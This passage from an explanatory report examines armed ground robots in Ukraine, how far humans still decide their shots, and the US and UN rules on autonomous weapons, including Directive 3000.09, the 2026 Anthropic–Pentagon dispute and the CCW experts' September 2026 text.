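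Varenikova's April 2026 New York Times article, *Killer robots are coming, and the battlefield will never look the same*, gives a much higher figure, citing the ministry for more than 9,000 missions in a single month by robots with explosives, guns or rockets. That is probably the month's total for all ground robots, armed or not. Zelensky counted about 22,000 missions of every kind in three months, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*, and most of the roughly 10,000 in April were supply runs.

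Yuliia Trybushna of the manufacturer NUMO Robotics told Asia Times that combat robots are still uncommon because armies have not yet worked out how to use them in large numbers. SWORDS had the same problem in Iraq, though Ukraine has far more robots to experiment with. One unit that tried machine-gun robots now uses them mainly for supplies. An officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five because of rough ground and Russian drones.

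### Control links in Syria and Ukraine

Russia had earlier tried a much heavier armed robot in Syria, the Uran-9, which carried a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. It performed poorly. Army Recognition's *Ukraine’s TW-12.7 Combat Droid Outflanks Russian MT-LB Carrier Signaling Robotic Warfare Shift* reports that Russian assessments listed limited autonomy, loss of situational awareness and persistent communication problems. An operator who loses contact with such a machine cannot fire its cannon or drive it to safety.

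Ukraine's operators have better links, largely because of the satellite internet service Starlink. In *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026), Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says Starlink is "not impervious" to jamming but can switch frequencies quickly. In February 2026 Starlink blocked the Russian military from using its terminals, which gave Ukraine an advantage.

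A satellite link also weakens Shay's objection that operators in a town had to watch their own surroundings as well as the screen. Ukrainian operators can work from kilometres away, so they can give the screen their full attention.

### Forty-five days at a crossroads

The most famous of these robots is the Droid TW 12.7, a small tracked vehicle made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid and armed with a heavy machine gun. In 2025, a unit called NC13 reportedly used one to hold a position for 45 days with no soldiers present.

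In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps described how the robot was used. Aerial drones watched the area and detected movement. Once someone had confirmed a threat, the operator, about 10 kilometres away, received a signal and fired the robot's machine gun. Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought* adds that a local command and observation post requested each deployment.

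The operator fired, but other people had chosen where the robot should go and may have chosen the targets. Nobody has published who confirmed a threat or how long that took. An operator who is told a threat has been confirmed is a little like the Patriot crews, who received a symbol. But here the confirmation came from people watching live video, and the operator could look again through the robot's own camera.

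The robot reported to have held a frontline position for six weeks was there only intermittently. NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told Business Insider that it covered several positions and left every two days so that a crew 4 kilometres behind the front could reload and recharge it. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* reports that it also withdrew to cover each evening. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* reports that the Russians were "continuously under fire", but the gun carried only 300 rounds, enough for well under a minute of continuous fire. If the crew reloaded it every two days, it could fire about six rounds an hour on average. The robot must have spent nearly all its time waiting, which suggests that people often had time to judge what they saw.

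Reports also disagree on the date of the operation. Washington Technology puts it in the summer of 2025 and Business Insider in December. Autumn is most likely, because Zinkevych said that his company was created in September and Euromaidan Press reported the operation on 20 November. According to LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks*, Zinkevych also said that the Russians never discovered or hit the robot. That would be unusual, since Varenikova reports that most ground robots last about a day before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them.

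### The armoured carrier near Kostyantynivka

On 10 December 2025 Ukraine's official military outlet published footage of another Droid TW 12.7 attacking a Russian MT-LB, an armoured troop carrier, on a road at night. The attack happened on or just before 29 November, according to Trench Art (2025).

In Army Recognition's account, the operator spotted the carrier through the robot's thermal sight and fired short bursts through its thin side armour. The carrier lost its steering and rolled past within centimetres of the robot. The operator then fired into the troop compartment at the back. Trench Art reports at least four bodies nearby. One person detected the target, aimed the gun and fired, perhaps with help from the turret's tracking software. The operator's distance from the robot is not public.

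Army Recognition describes a prepared ambush, but Militarnyi's *5th Brigade’s UGV Shot Down a Russian MT-LB at Close Range* reports that the operator noticed the carrier during a front-line test, and Trench Art also calls the clash unplanned. A chance meeting would have left the operator much less time than an ambush, in which they could have worked out beforehand which vehicles to expect on that road. At an assumed 30 kilometres an hour, a carrier covers 100 metres in 12 seconds.

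Twelve seconds may be enough to recognise an armoured vehicle, which is easier than judging a man on foot. But Ukraine has MT-LBs too, so the operator could not tell whose vehicle it was from its shape alone, and also needed to know that no Ukrainian vehicle was due on the road.

### Assaults without infantry

In April 2026 Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken an enemy position using only ground robots and drones, for the first time in the war. Experts quoted in *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (The Moscow Times, 2026) said the statement was mainly a PR move. It is unclear which operation he meant. Varenikova identifies an assault in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025, while 404 Media suggests one from December 2025. According to Ryan's *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026), Ukraine had already attacked near Lyptsi with dozens of ground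 robots and aerial drones in December 2024.

The assaults of 2026 were more elaborate. In late February, Russian soldiers were occupying a school in Kupiansk and had hung nets over the windows to keep drones out. The Khartiia Corps of Ukraine's National Guard sent robots through a snowstorm at night. One fired rockets at the building to force the defenders away from the windows, and two others drove up and exploded. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach, who planned the assault, told Varenikova that the building collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside. The drivers and pilots were in a city far from the front. Khartiia said in Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces* that dozens of planners, scouts, operators and mechanics had worked on the mission.

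In July the 33rd Separate Assault Regiment attacked two houses with two machine-gun robots and several aerial drones, and reported killing all five Russians there. Intelligence had located the soldiers, and small drones helped direct the fire. A commander quoted in Kramarenko's *The Ukrainian military has shown ground robots armed with machine guns* said that in intercepted radio messages the Russians reported machine-gun fire without realising it came from robots.

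Robots also supported infantry in Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive around Lyman that Ukraine revealed in September. Ryan reports that heavy drones carried ground robots to the flanks and rear of Russian positions, while other robots cleared obstacles, laid mines and fired grenade launchers.

| Engagement | Who detected the target | Who aimed and fired | Operator's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
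| Crossroads, probably autumn 2025 | Aerial drones and the people watching their video | Operator | About 10 km |
| Armoured carrier, November 2025 | Operator, through a thermal sight | Operator | Not published |
| Kupiansk school, February 2026 | Not published | Several operators | In a distant city |
| Two houses, July 2026 | Intelligence, then aerial drones | Several operators | Not published |

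In the planned assaults, the Ukrainians knew about the building before the robots set off, so the most important judgement, whether civilians might be sheltering inside, did not depend on anyone's reaction time. Planners had to make that judgement before the attack, because an operator looking at a wall through a camera could not tell who was behind it.

Nearly all of these accounts come from the units or the makers, who choose which videos to release. DevDroid sells the robots, and NC13 raises money from the public, so they are much less likely to post a failed attack or a burst of fire at the wrong person. A Reuters visit to NC13, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, is a partial exception. The journalists watched operators in a command centre spray a line of trees with a robot's machine gun. This confirms that soldiers fire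 these guns remotely, but it doesn't show how well they identify targets. In Al Jazeera's *What Do Ukraine's Robot Soldiers Mean For The Future Of Warfare*, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark asked whether armies leave "enough time and space" for human judgement. The units have not published the figures needed to answer her question, such as how long operators look at a target before they shoot.

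### What the software does

The units claim more independence for their robots in driving than in any other task. In November 2026 UA.News reported that a robot had travelled nearly 20 kilometres without an operator's intervention. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model, and the robot used cameras and other sensors to avoid obstacles. Driving autonomously helps if Starlink fails and lets the operator watch for mines and drones, but it involves no decision to shoot.

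DevDroid has added a system that uses software and several cameras, including thermal ones, to help operators detect soldiers from further away, according to the Lowy Institute. On the Droid TW 12.7, software steadies the gun, follows a target someone has designated and calculates where to aim. Army Recognition reports that a person always decides whether to open fire.

An officer with the call sign Afghan gave the BBC a practical reason for this: a robot might misidentify somebody or attack a civilian. He also said that many limits on the robots were self-imposed because of ethics and the laws of war. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that Ukrainian forces still operate where children and elderly people live, and that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill.

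Danylo Tsvok, head of Ukraine's Defence AI Centre, gives a less reassuring reason for stopping short of full autonomy. UNIAN's *Перша у світі бойова місія без людини*, a Ukrainian news report, quotes him as saying that AI can automate part of the process of finding and striking targets, but that the goal is effectiveness on the battlefield, not 100 per cent autonomy. By that standard, an autonomous gun would be acceptable if it were effective enough.

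### Jamming, scarce operators and fast drones

Jamming is the most obvious reason to make the robots more autonomous. Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block Starlink, because Ukrainian drones keep destroying its truck-sized jammers. If this work succeeds, Ukraine will need another way to control its robots. Fibre-optic cables are one option, but they can break. Tollast expects the Ukrainians to work hard on full autonomy and thinks they will "probably crack the problem at scale". Noone adds, however, that even advanced navigation software still fails on churned-up ground.

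A robot that has lost its link needs to be able to drive, but not necessarily to shoot. DevDroid is developing a system that would keep its robots out of the fight if they lose contact with the operator, by bringing them home. The robots the company wants to build later would be autonomous weapons, because they would travel to a place, watch for enemy soldiers, engage them "if necessary" and return after a set time.

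Armies can also make the link harder to break by using a mesh network, in which drones, robots and ground stations pass signals to one another so that the operator does not depend on a single connection. A former commander told Asia Times that armies essentially need such networks to use ground robots in large numbers. A mesh network seems a better first response to jamming than autonomous fire, because it leaves the decision to fire with the operator.

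Ukraine is also short of people to control the robots. Officials told Washington Technology that a ground robot is much harder to operate than an aerial drone because it meets more obstacles, and that a good drone pilot cannot simply switch to operating one. Keeping 1,000 armed robots in action around the clock would take 3,000 operators working eight-hour shifts, with one for each robot. If each operator controlled four robots, 750 would be enough. That would be very tempting for an army short of soldiers, but operators would have less time for each decision whenever several of their robots met the enemy at once.

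The best argument for automatic fire is the need to defend against small, fast drones. Russia hunts ground robots with FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers into a target by video. Fakti.bg's *Ukrainian Robots Are Already Taking Down Russian FPV Drones* reports that robots have already stopped some drones, though most of the defensive systems are still in testing or limited use. In June the 3rd Army Corps unveiled a ground robot that could reportedly detect, track and engage aerial targets by itself.

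The operator in the earlier example had 5 seconds to judge an approaching drone with nobody aboard, so the case for automation is close to the one for C-RAM. But a machine gun shooting at a low drone fires almost level with the ground, and its bullets can hit people beyond the target. The same gun can also shoot at soldiers, so a small change in software could extend its automatic mode to them. Some Ukrainian robots fire nets at drones instead. Automating a net launcher is far less worrying because a false alarm usually wastes only a net.

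### Claims of autonomous killing

Some descriptions suggest that ground robots already choose whom to shoot. Khomenko writes in *Ukraine's Machine-Gun Robot Takes on Russian Assault* that the lighter Droid TW-7.62 has AI for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". The article is based on a March 2026 statement from DevDroid.

Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault* lists detection, acquisition and tracking for the same robot, but not engagement. razomua.media's *Robot Droid TW-7.62 killed two Russian soldiers at 300 m* reports that in another attack with a TW-7.62, at about 300 metres, the operator found the target, fixed on it and opened fire. The BBC report from March also described DevDroid's autonomous missions to engage the enemy as a future plan. So "engagement" in Khomenko's article may well mean keeping the gun on a target after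 a person has picked it. There is no good evidence that the robot has shot anyone without an operator's decision.

A more serious claim concerns aerial drones. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, August 2026) discussed a report that had surfaced on 10 June. The report alleged that, around mid-2024, ten Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without human approval.

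The claim comes only from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer who may have inside knowledge but also has a commercial reason to make Ukrainian drones sound advanced. Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. The report is plausible because the parts of such a system exist, but nobody has publicly confirmed the killings. Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs to check. Even if the killings happened, they would not show that a ground robot can do the same.

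The term "fully autonomous" can mean different things. Noone writes that it increasingly describes the aerial drones on both sides. If a pilot chooses a vehicle and the drone steers itself through the last stretch, a person has still selected the target. The Chasiv Yar claim is different because the software allegedly selected the people to target.

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, launched an "Army of Robots", a network of private companies, on 26 September 2026. The network is linked to a firm he is founding with backing from Alex Karp, the chief executive of the American software company Palantir. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) reports that the goals are for a humanoid robot to strike a Russian soldier within six months, and for robots and drones working together under "shared algorithms" to take a position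 without infantry within a year.

Both deadlines fall in 2027. The first goal looks doubtful, since the Ukrainian army itself has described humanoid robots as heavy, expensive and prone to falling over. Ukraine claims to have already achieved most of the second, so only the shared algorithms would be new. They might only coordinate the vehicles' movements, or they might also divide up the targets, which would give software a larger role in deciding whom to attack.

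### Surrendering to a robot

Surrender is difficult for any of these weapons to handle, because a lawful target can become a protected person in seconds. In the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025, several robots, each carrying 66 pounds of explosives, approached a Russian trench. One exploded while the others stayed back. Varenikova reports that a cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender" then appeared above the trench, and two soldiers came out and were taken prisoner.

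Some Russian soldiers have surrendered to armed ground robots. Footage released in January 2026 showed three Russians approaching a robot one after another with their hands raised, according to SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026). In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), a Ukrainian instructor describes soldiers who heard a machine gun nearby and gave up, unaware that no person was behind it. Soldiers who make that mistake might call out to the gunner, but this helps only if the robot has a microphone.

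A remote operator with an ordinary camera could read the cardboard and keep the other robots back. The words would probably be invisible on a thermal sight, though raised arms would show up well. If only the machine is in danger, the operator can also wait, as Arkin argued of robots in general. But an operator cannot search prisoners, bandage their wounds or shield them from their own side. ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners* (2026) describes four Russians who left a dugout, following orders from a loudspeaker on a Ukrainian aerial drone. A Russian drone attacked them on the way, and only two survived.

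A soldier may not get the chance to surrender even when a person controls the weapon. After the Kupiansk school collapsed, one Russian crawled out, and a Ukrainian aerial drone killed him. Kopach does not say whether the man was armed, badly wounded or trying to surrender. The attack was probably lawful if he could still fight and had not surrendered, but not if his wounds had put him out of action. The operators had known for hours that they would attack the building, but whoever flew the drone had to decide whether to attack a man who had only just appeared.

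Software could probably recognise raised hands in good light, as the SGR-A1 reportedly did, but it would have more trouble with a cardboard sign. Ukraine has published instructions for surrendering to an aerial drone. Soldiers can send a text message in advance, wait for the drone and follow it with their hands up. A fixed signal makes surrender easier for both software and people to recognise, but some soldiers may never have seen the instructions.

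Sparrow's exception for autonomous weapons whose targets have little chance to surrender does not fit ground robots well, because they are slow. The Droid TW 12.7, with a top speed of about 7 kilometres an hour, takes over two and a half minutes to cover the last 300 metres. The soldiers at Kharkiv needed only enough time to write on a piece of cardboard to surrender. A gun left at a crossroads for weeks gives people even longer. Like a border sentry gun, it would need to recognise surrender reliably before an army let it fire by itself.

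For now, software would be more useful for blocking some of the operator's shots. If it detected raised hands, it could block the shot and make the operator look again, without ever treating the absence of raised hands as permission to fire. Some attackers might fake a surrender to get close, which is a war crime. If the robot is alone, Ukraine would lose a machine that sells for less than $30,000. The risk is much greater if soldiers are in a trench behind it, and the operator would then need a quick way to override the block.

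## United States rules on autonomous weapons

To acquire one of the armed robots now used in Ukraine, the US Army would have to follow Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive sets standards for design, testing and training, and determines which weapons senior officials must approve before anyone builds or uses them. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

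Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the policy in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted it, according to CNAS's introduction to *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023). He later wrote one of the definitions of meaningful human control with Michael Horowitz, and his work on the policy may be why their definition also stresses testing and training.

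The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Its announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), said the core was unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed the revision was not radical but called the policy inadequate. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new text was meant to help bring autonomous weapons into service.

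### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Because the rule includes commanders, the judgement can be made well before the weapon fires. An officer who chooses the place, the hours and the type of target may satisfy the rule even if nobody looks at the person the gun later shoots. Article 36, which wants human control over each attack, would reject that arrangement.

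The Pentagon could have kept the flexible rule for weapons that shoot at objects and written a stricter one for weapons that shoot at people. Supporters of the vague wording can point out that no single rule suits both a mortar bomb and a man on foot, but separate rules would address that.

The limits on time and place work similarly. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. This should guard against a robot straying into the next village. But the rule does not limit what the commander may intend, so a commander could order a border gun to run for a month, long enough for a civilian to wander in.

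The Department of Defense is more specific about testing. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after software changes. Training must cover the weapon's limitations, and the controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. The rules on training and controls address problems that contributed to the Patriot shootdowns in 2003.

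Such rules depend on enforcement. Five years after the first version of the directive, Hawley was still complaining that Patriot crews got little more training than before. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) also reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

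An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, once before formal development and again before it enters service. Three senior officials must agree each time: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary responsible for research (the first time) or acquisition (the second). They check the design against the rules on human judgement, time, place and testing. Each approval also requires a legal review.

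Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that fire at objects to defend a base or a crewed vehicle against very fast or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that fire at objects to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

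The directive's list of exemptions includes no autonomous weapon that selects and shoots people. But Patriot, which killed three airmen, would probably qualify for the second exemption in its automatic mode. The directive does not distinguish between empty objects and those with people inside.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for "urgent military need". SWORDS began with an urgent request from the Army, so an armed ground robot could realistically receive such a waiver. The rules on testing and human judgement would still apply.

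Outsiders cannot tell how well the review works. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report to Congress that found no weapon was known to have gone through the review. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The exemptions may be so broad that few weapons needed approval, or officials may have approved some in secret.

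### One robot in two settings

A tracked robot armed with a machine gun might guard a gate. In its first setting, the software outlines people on a screen, follows whoever the operator selects and steadies the gun, but the operator decides whether to fire. This makes the robot a semi-autonomous weapon, so it needs tests, training and a legal review but no senior approval. No specific rule stops the army from giving one operator several robots, which could leave much less time to judge each person.

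In its second setting, the software selects anyone who comes within range and fires after eight seconds unless the operator stops it. This makes the robot an autonomous weapon, which needs senior approval twice. Once approved, it may shoot people whom nobody has chosen. Removing the operator's stop button would not change its category for the review, though the officials might be less willing to approve it.

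| What the robot can do | Senior review | What a person does about each target |
|---|---|---|
| Operator selects a person and fires | No | Selects it |
| Software selects people, operator can stop it | Yes | Nothing, unless stopping the gun |
| Software selects people, nobody watches | Yes | Nothing |
| Both operator-fired and self-selecting settings | Yes | Depends on the setting |
| Software selects only drones attacking the base or the robot, operator can stop it | No | Nothing, unless stopping the gun |

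The rule for a robot with both settings is sensible because a unit cannot avoid the review by promising never to use the second setting, as a buyer of the Super aEgis II might. A unit would also need a senior review before using an exempt anti-drone gun against soldiers. On paper, that requirement addresses the worry that a small software change could turn a robot's anti-drone gun on people.

Even in the operator-fired setting, the directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Its example is a particular formation of tanks. A squad of soldiers would seem to count as well, so the operator could mark six men once and let the software shoot them one after another. If the fourth man dropped his rifle and raised his hands after the first shot, the laws of war would protect him, but the operator's judgement of him would be out of date and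 the software might not detect his surrender. The directive would not have required senior approval for this robot.

Software may also pick the target before the robot is involved. Suppose a program at headquarters recommends a man as a target, an officer accepts the recommendation after 20 seconds, and the robot's operator fires. The robot is still semi-autonomous, and the directive does not apply to the program because it is not part of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to shot as a weapon system. The policy would then cover the officer's 20-second check, but reviewers would have to examine a great deal of ordinary military software.

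### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The argument over these rules became public in early 2026 because of a contract dispute. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks. It rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance.

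Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The company also insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force, according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV.

The Pentagon's policy implies that the law, rather than a supplier, should set the limits. A presidential memorandum in June added the practical reason that no company should be able to block or disable software that troops depend on.

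In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic. An unsigned article on PureSource News reports that the government cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, calling the company a supply chain risk, and that Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits. A court could rule on whether the cancellation was lawful without deciding how much human judgement a weapon needs.

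The Pentagon has a point that voters did not choose Anthropic to make military policy, and an army cannot safely rely on software that its maker may switch off during a battle. But a company can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail. "Any lawful use" also restricts little here, because the Pentagon's own directive permits autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's terms were stricter than the directive.

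It is unclear how much stricter this is, because "fully autonomous" is not one of the directive's categories. A gun that fires unless an operator stops it might not count as fully autonomous, but it would hardly leave the final decision to a human.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on how American forces choose targets. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported on it in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the enemy's progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

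The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It says that using AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply any. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the laws of war, whatever tools they use.

A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine if the doctrine is about the future and the reply is only about the present. But the reply is too broad unless "AI" excludes older automation, because C-RAM selects and shoots at incoming rockets without human command. The official did not explain which decisions are critical.

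The doctrine's argument from speed is partly circular. According to the doctrine, AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it and "increase the tempo of operations". The faster tempo then becomes a reason to take people out of the decision, even though commanders choose part of that tempo.

Targeting mistakes can also come from outdated information rather than rushed decisions. During the American war with Iran in 2026, a missile hit a school near a military base in Minab. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) gives a death toll of 175, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed an out-of-date record, since the school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. If he is right, an extra minute would not have helped an operator catch the mistake without a newer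 record. Bloomberg reported that some targeting experts want more automation for this reason, such as an automatic check against public maps that flags anything odd for a person to review.

### A new directive within 90 days

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. No new version had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, so the 2023 text, the latest publicly known version, may no longer be current.

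The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might contain. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems rigorously and keep them reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. A weapon whose operator can veto its shots could meet that definition, and so perhaps could one whose operator can only switch it off after it has shot the wrong person. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to keep or drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

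A yearly review could help, because the directive went more than ten years without a major revision while the technology changed a great deal. But reviewing it every year would also give each administration a regular chance to loosen the rules.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the hurry in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might then restrict American bases or flights. An enemy could also try to cause such an accident by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. He asked Hegseth six questions, including whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had its own staff working to prevent civilian harm.

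The Patriot shootdowns support his concern about friendly fire, since two of the three airmen killed were British. His warning about deliberate deception is more speculative, but the directive already requires testing against an enemy who tries to interfere.

### Kelly's amendment

Congress could make the rules harder to change by putting them into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added a section on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer credit the section to Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. Liang traces most of the wording to a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts to one that Kelly wrote with a House member.

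The text would put the directive's review process into law and require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Weapons would have to allow human supervision and include a means of stopping an attack and a fail-safe for manual control. They would also have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

The new supervision requirement goes further than the 2023 directive, which lets officials approve a weapon that nobody supervises. A robot that kept choosing targets after jamming cut off its operator would seem to break the new rule. After a death, target records would help investigators work out whether software or a person chose the target, if the Pentagon let them see the records.

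O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the amendment would block the removal of humans from the "kill chain". It would do so only in a limited sense, because the human could be a supervisor with a veto, and the text sets no minimum time to use it. The sentry with the eight-second limit might still be allowed. The amendment is an attempt to regulate lethal autonomous weapons while the Pentagon buys more of them. The committee largely endorsed these weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

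The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the bill to the full Senate. Kelly voted against it despite his amendment, because of the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and Trump's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress. In its version, the House committee asks the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues but leaves it more discretion.

Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the two chambers had yet to negotiate and pass a final bill as of 17 November, so the amendment's fate was still undecided. By then the Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027. If the negotiators drop the amendment, he will be well placed to try again.

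### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command is meant to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The team setting up the command is called Project Agincourt.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November requires the Pentagon to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The command should begin working by 1 October 2027. Formally creating it requires an act of Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass one. The Senate committee's draft bill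 proposes a similar command, so the idea has some support in both parties.

The memo describes the command's mission as quickly building large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheaper machines. The command would not by itself change who may decide to fire. Under the 2023 directive, most of the ground robots it bought would not need the senior review as long as people selected the targets.

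## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rules bind only American forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite them. Since 2014 governments have been trying to agree on international rules in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes three expert meetings between 2014 and 2016, after which the member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the states endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 they told the group to draft the "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

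The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its elements, a non-binding text, by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The official date was still 4 September because the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed to "stop the clock".

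It defines a lethal autonomous weapon by what the weapon can do. Sari (2026), a lawyer's study of target selection, quotes an earlier version by the chair, which covers any combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the operator. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said for the record hours before the adoption that only the capability matters, not the purpose of the design. A border gun like the Super aEgis II would therefore count even if its owner always kept it in the mode that needs a password. The sentry with an eight-second veto would seem to count too, since it can finish an attack while its operator does nothing.

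There is an exception for a weapon that attacks a "specific group of targets" chosen by people. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that the attackers have identified. The exception does not cover a system that picks its own targets from within a class.

Several states thought this exception was too generous. Ireland warned that an operator's assessment of a target "degrades over time" the longer the weapon runs and the further it travels, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Brazil had proposed tying the exception to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each member of the group. The chair kept his own wording, and the understanding he recorded sets no limit on how old the operator's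 identification may be.

The prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), bars states from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or cannot be used lawfully. It also bars them from aiming any autonomous weapon at civilians, or using one if they cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. None of these prohibitions concerns time, so they would allow a robot that gave its operator no chance to judge its targets, provided that those targets were lawful.

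A paragraph in the draft also told states not to make, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September. According to another United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

More cuts followed in the last hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final version dropped references to ethics, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of predictability may matter most, because ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had paired that requirement with the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate.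 The ban remains, but there is no agreed standard for how predictable a weapon has to be.

### Human judgement, and when it happens

The adopted text affirms that complying with the law requires human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch had urged states to put the word "human" before both "judgement" and "control", in its statement to the session on 1 September|Human Rights Watch.

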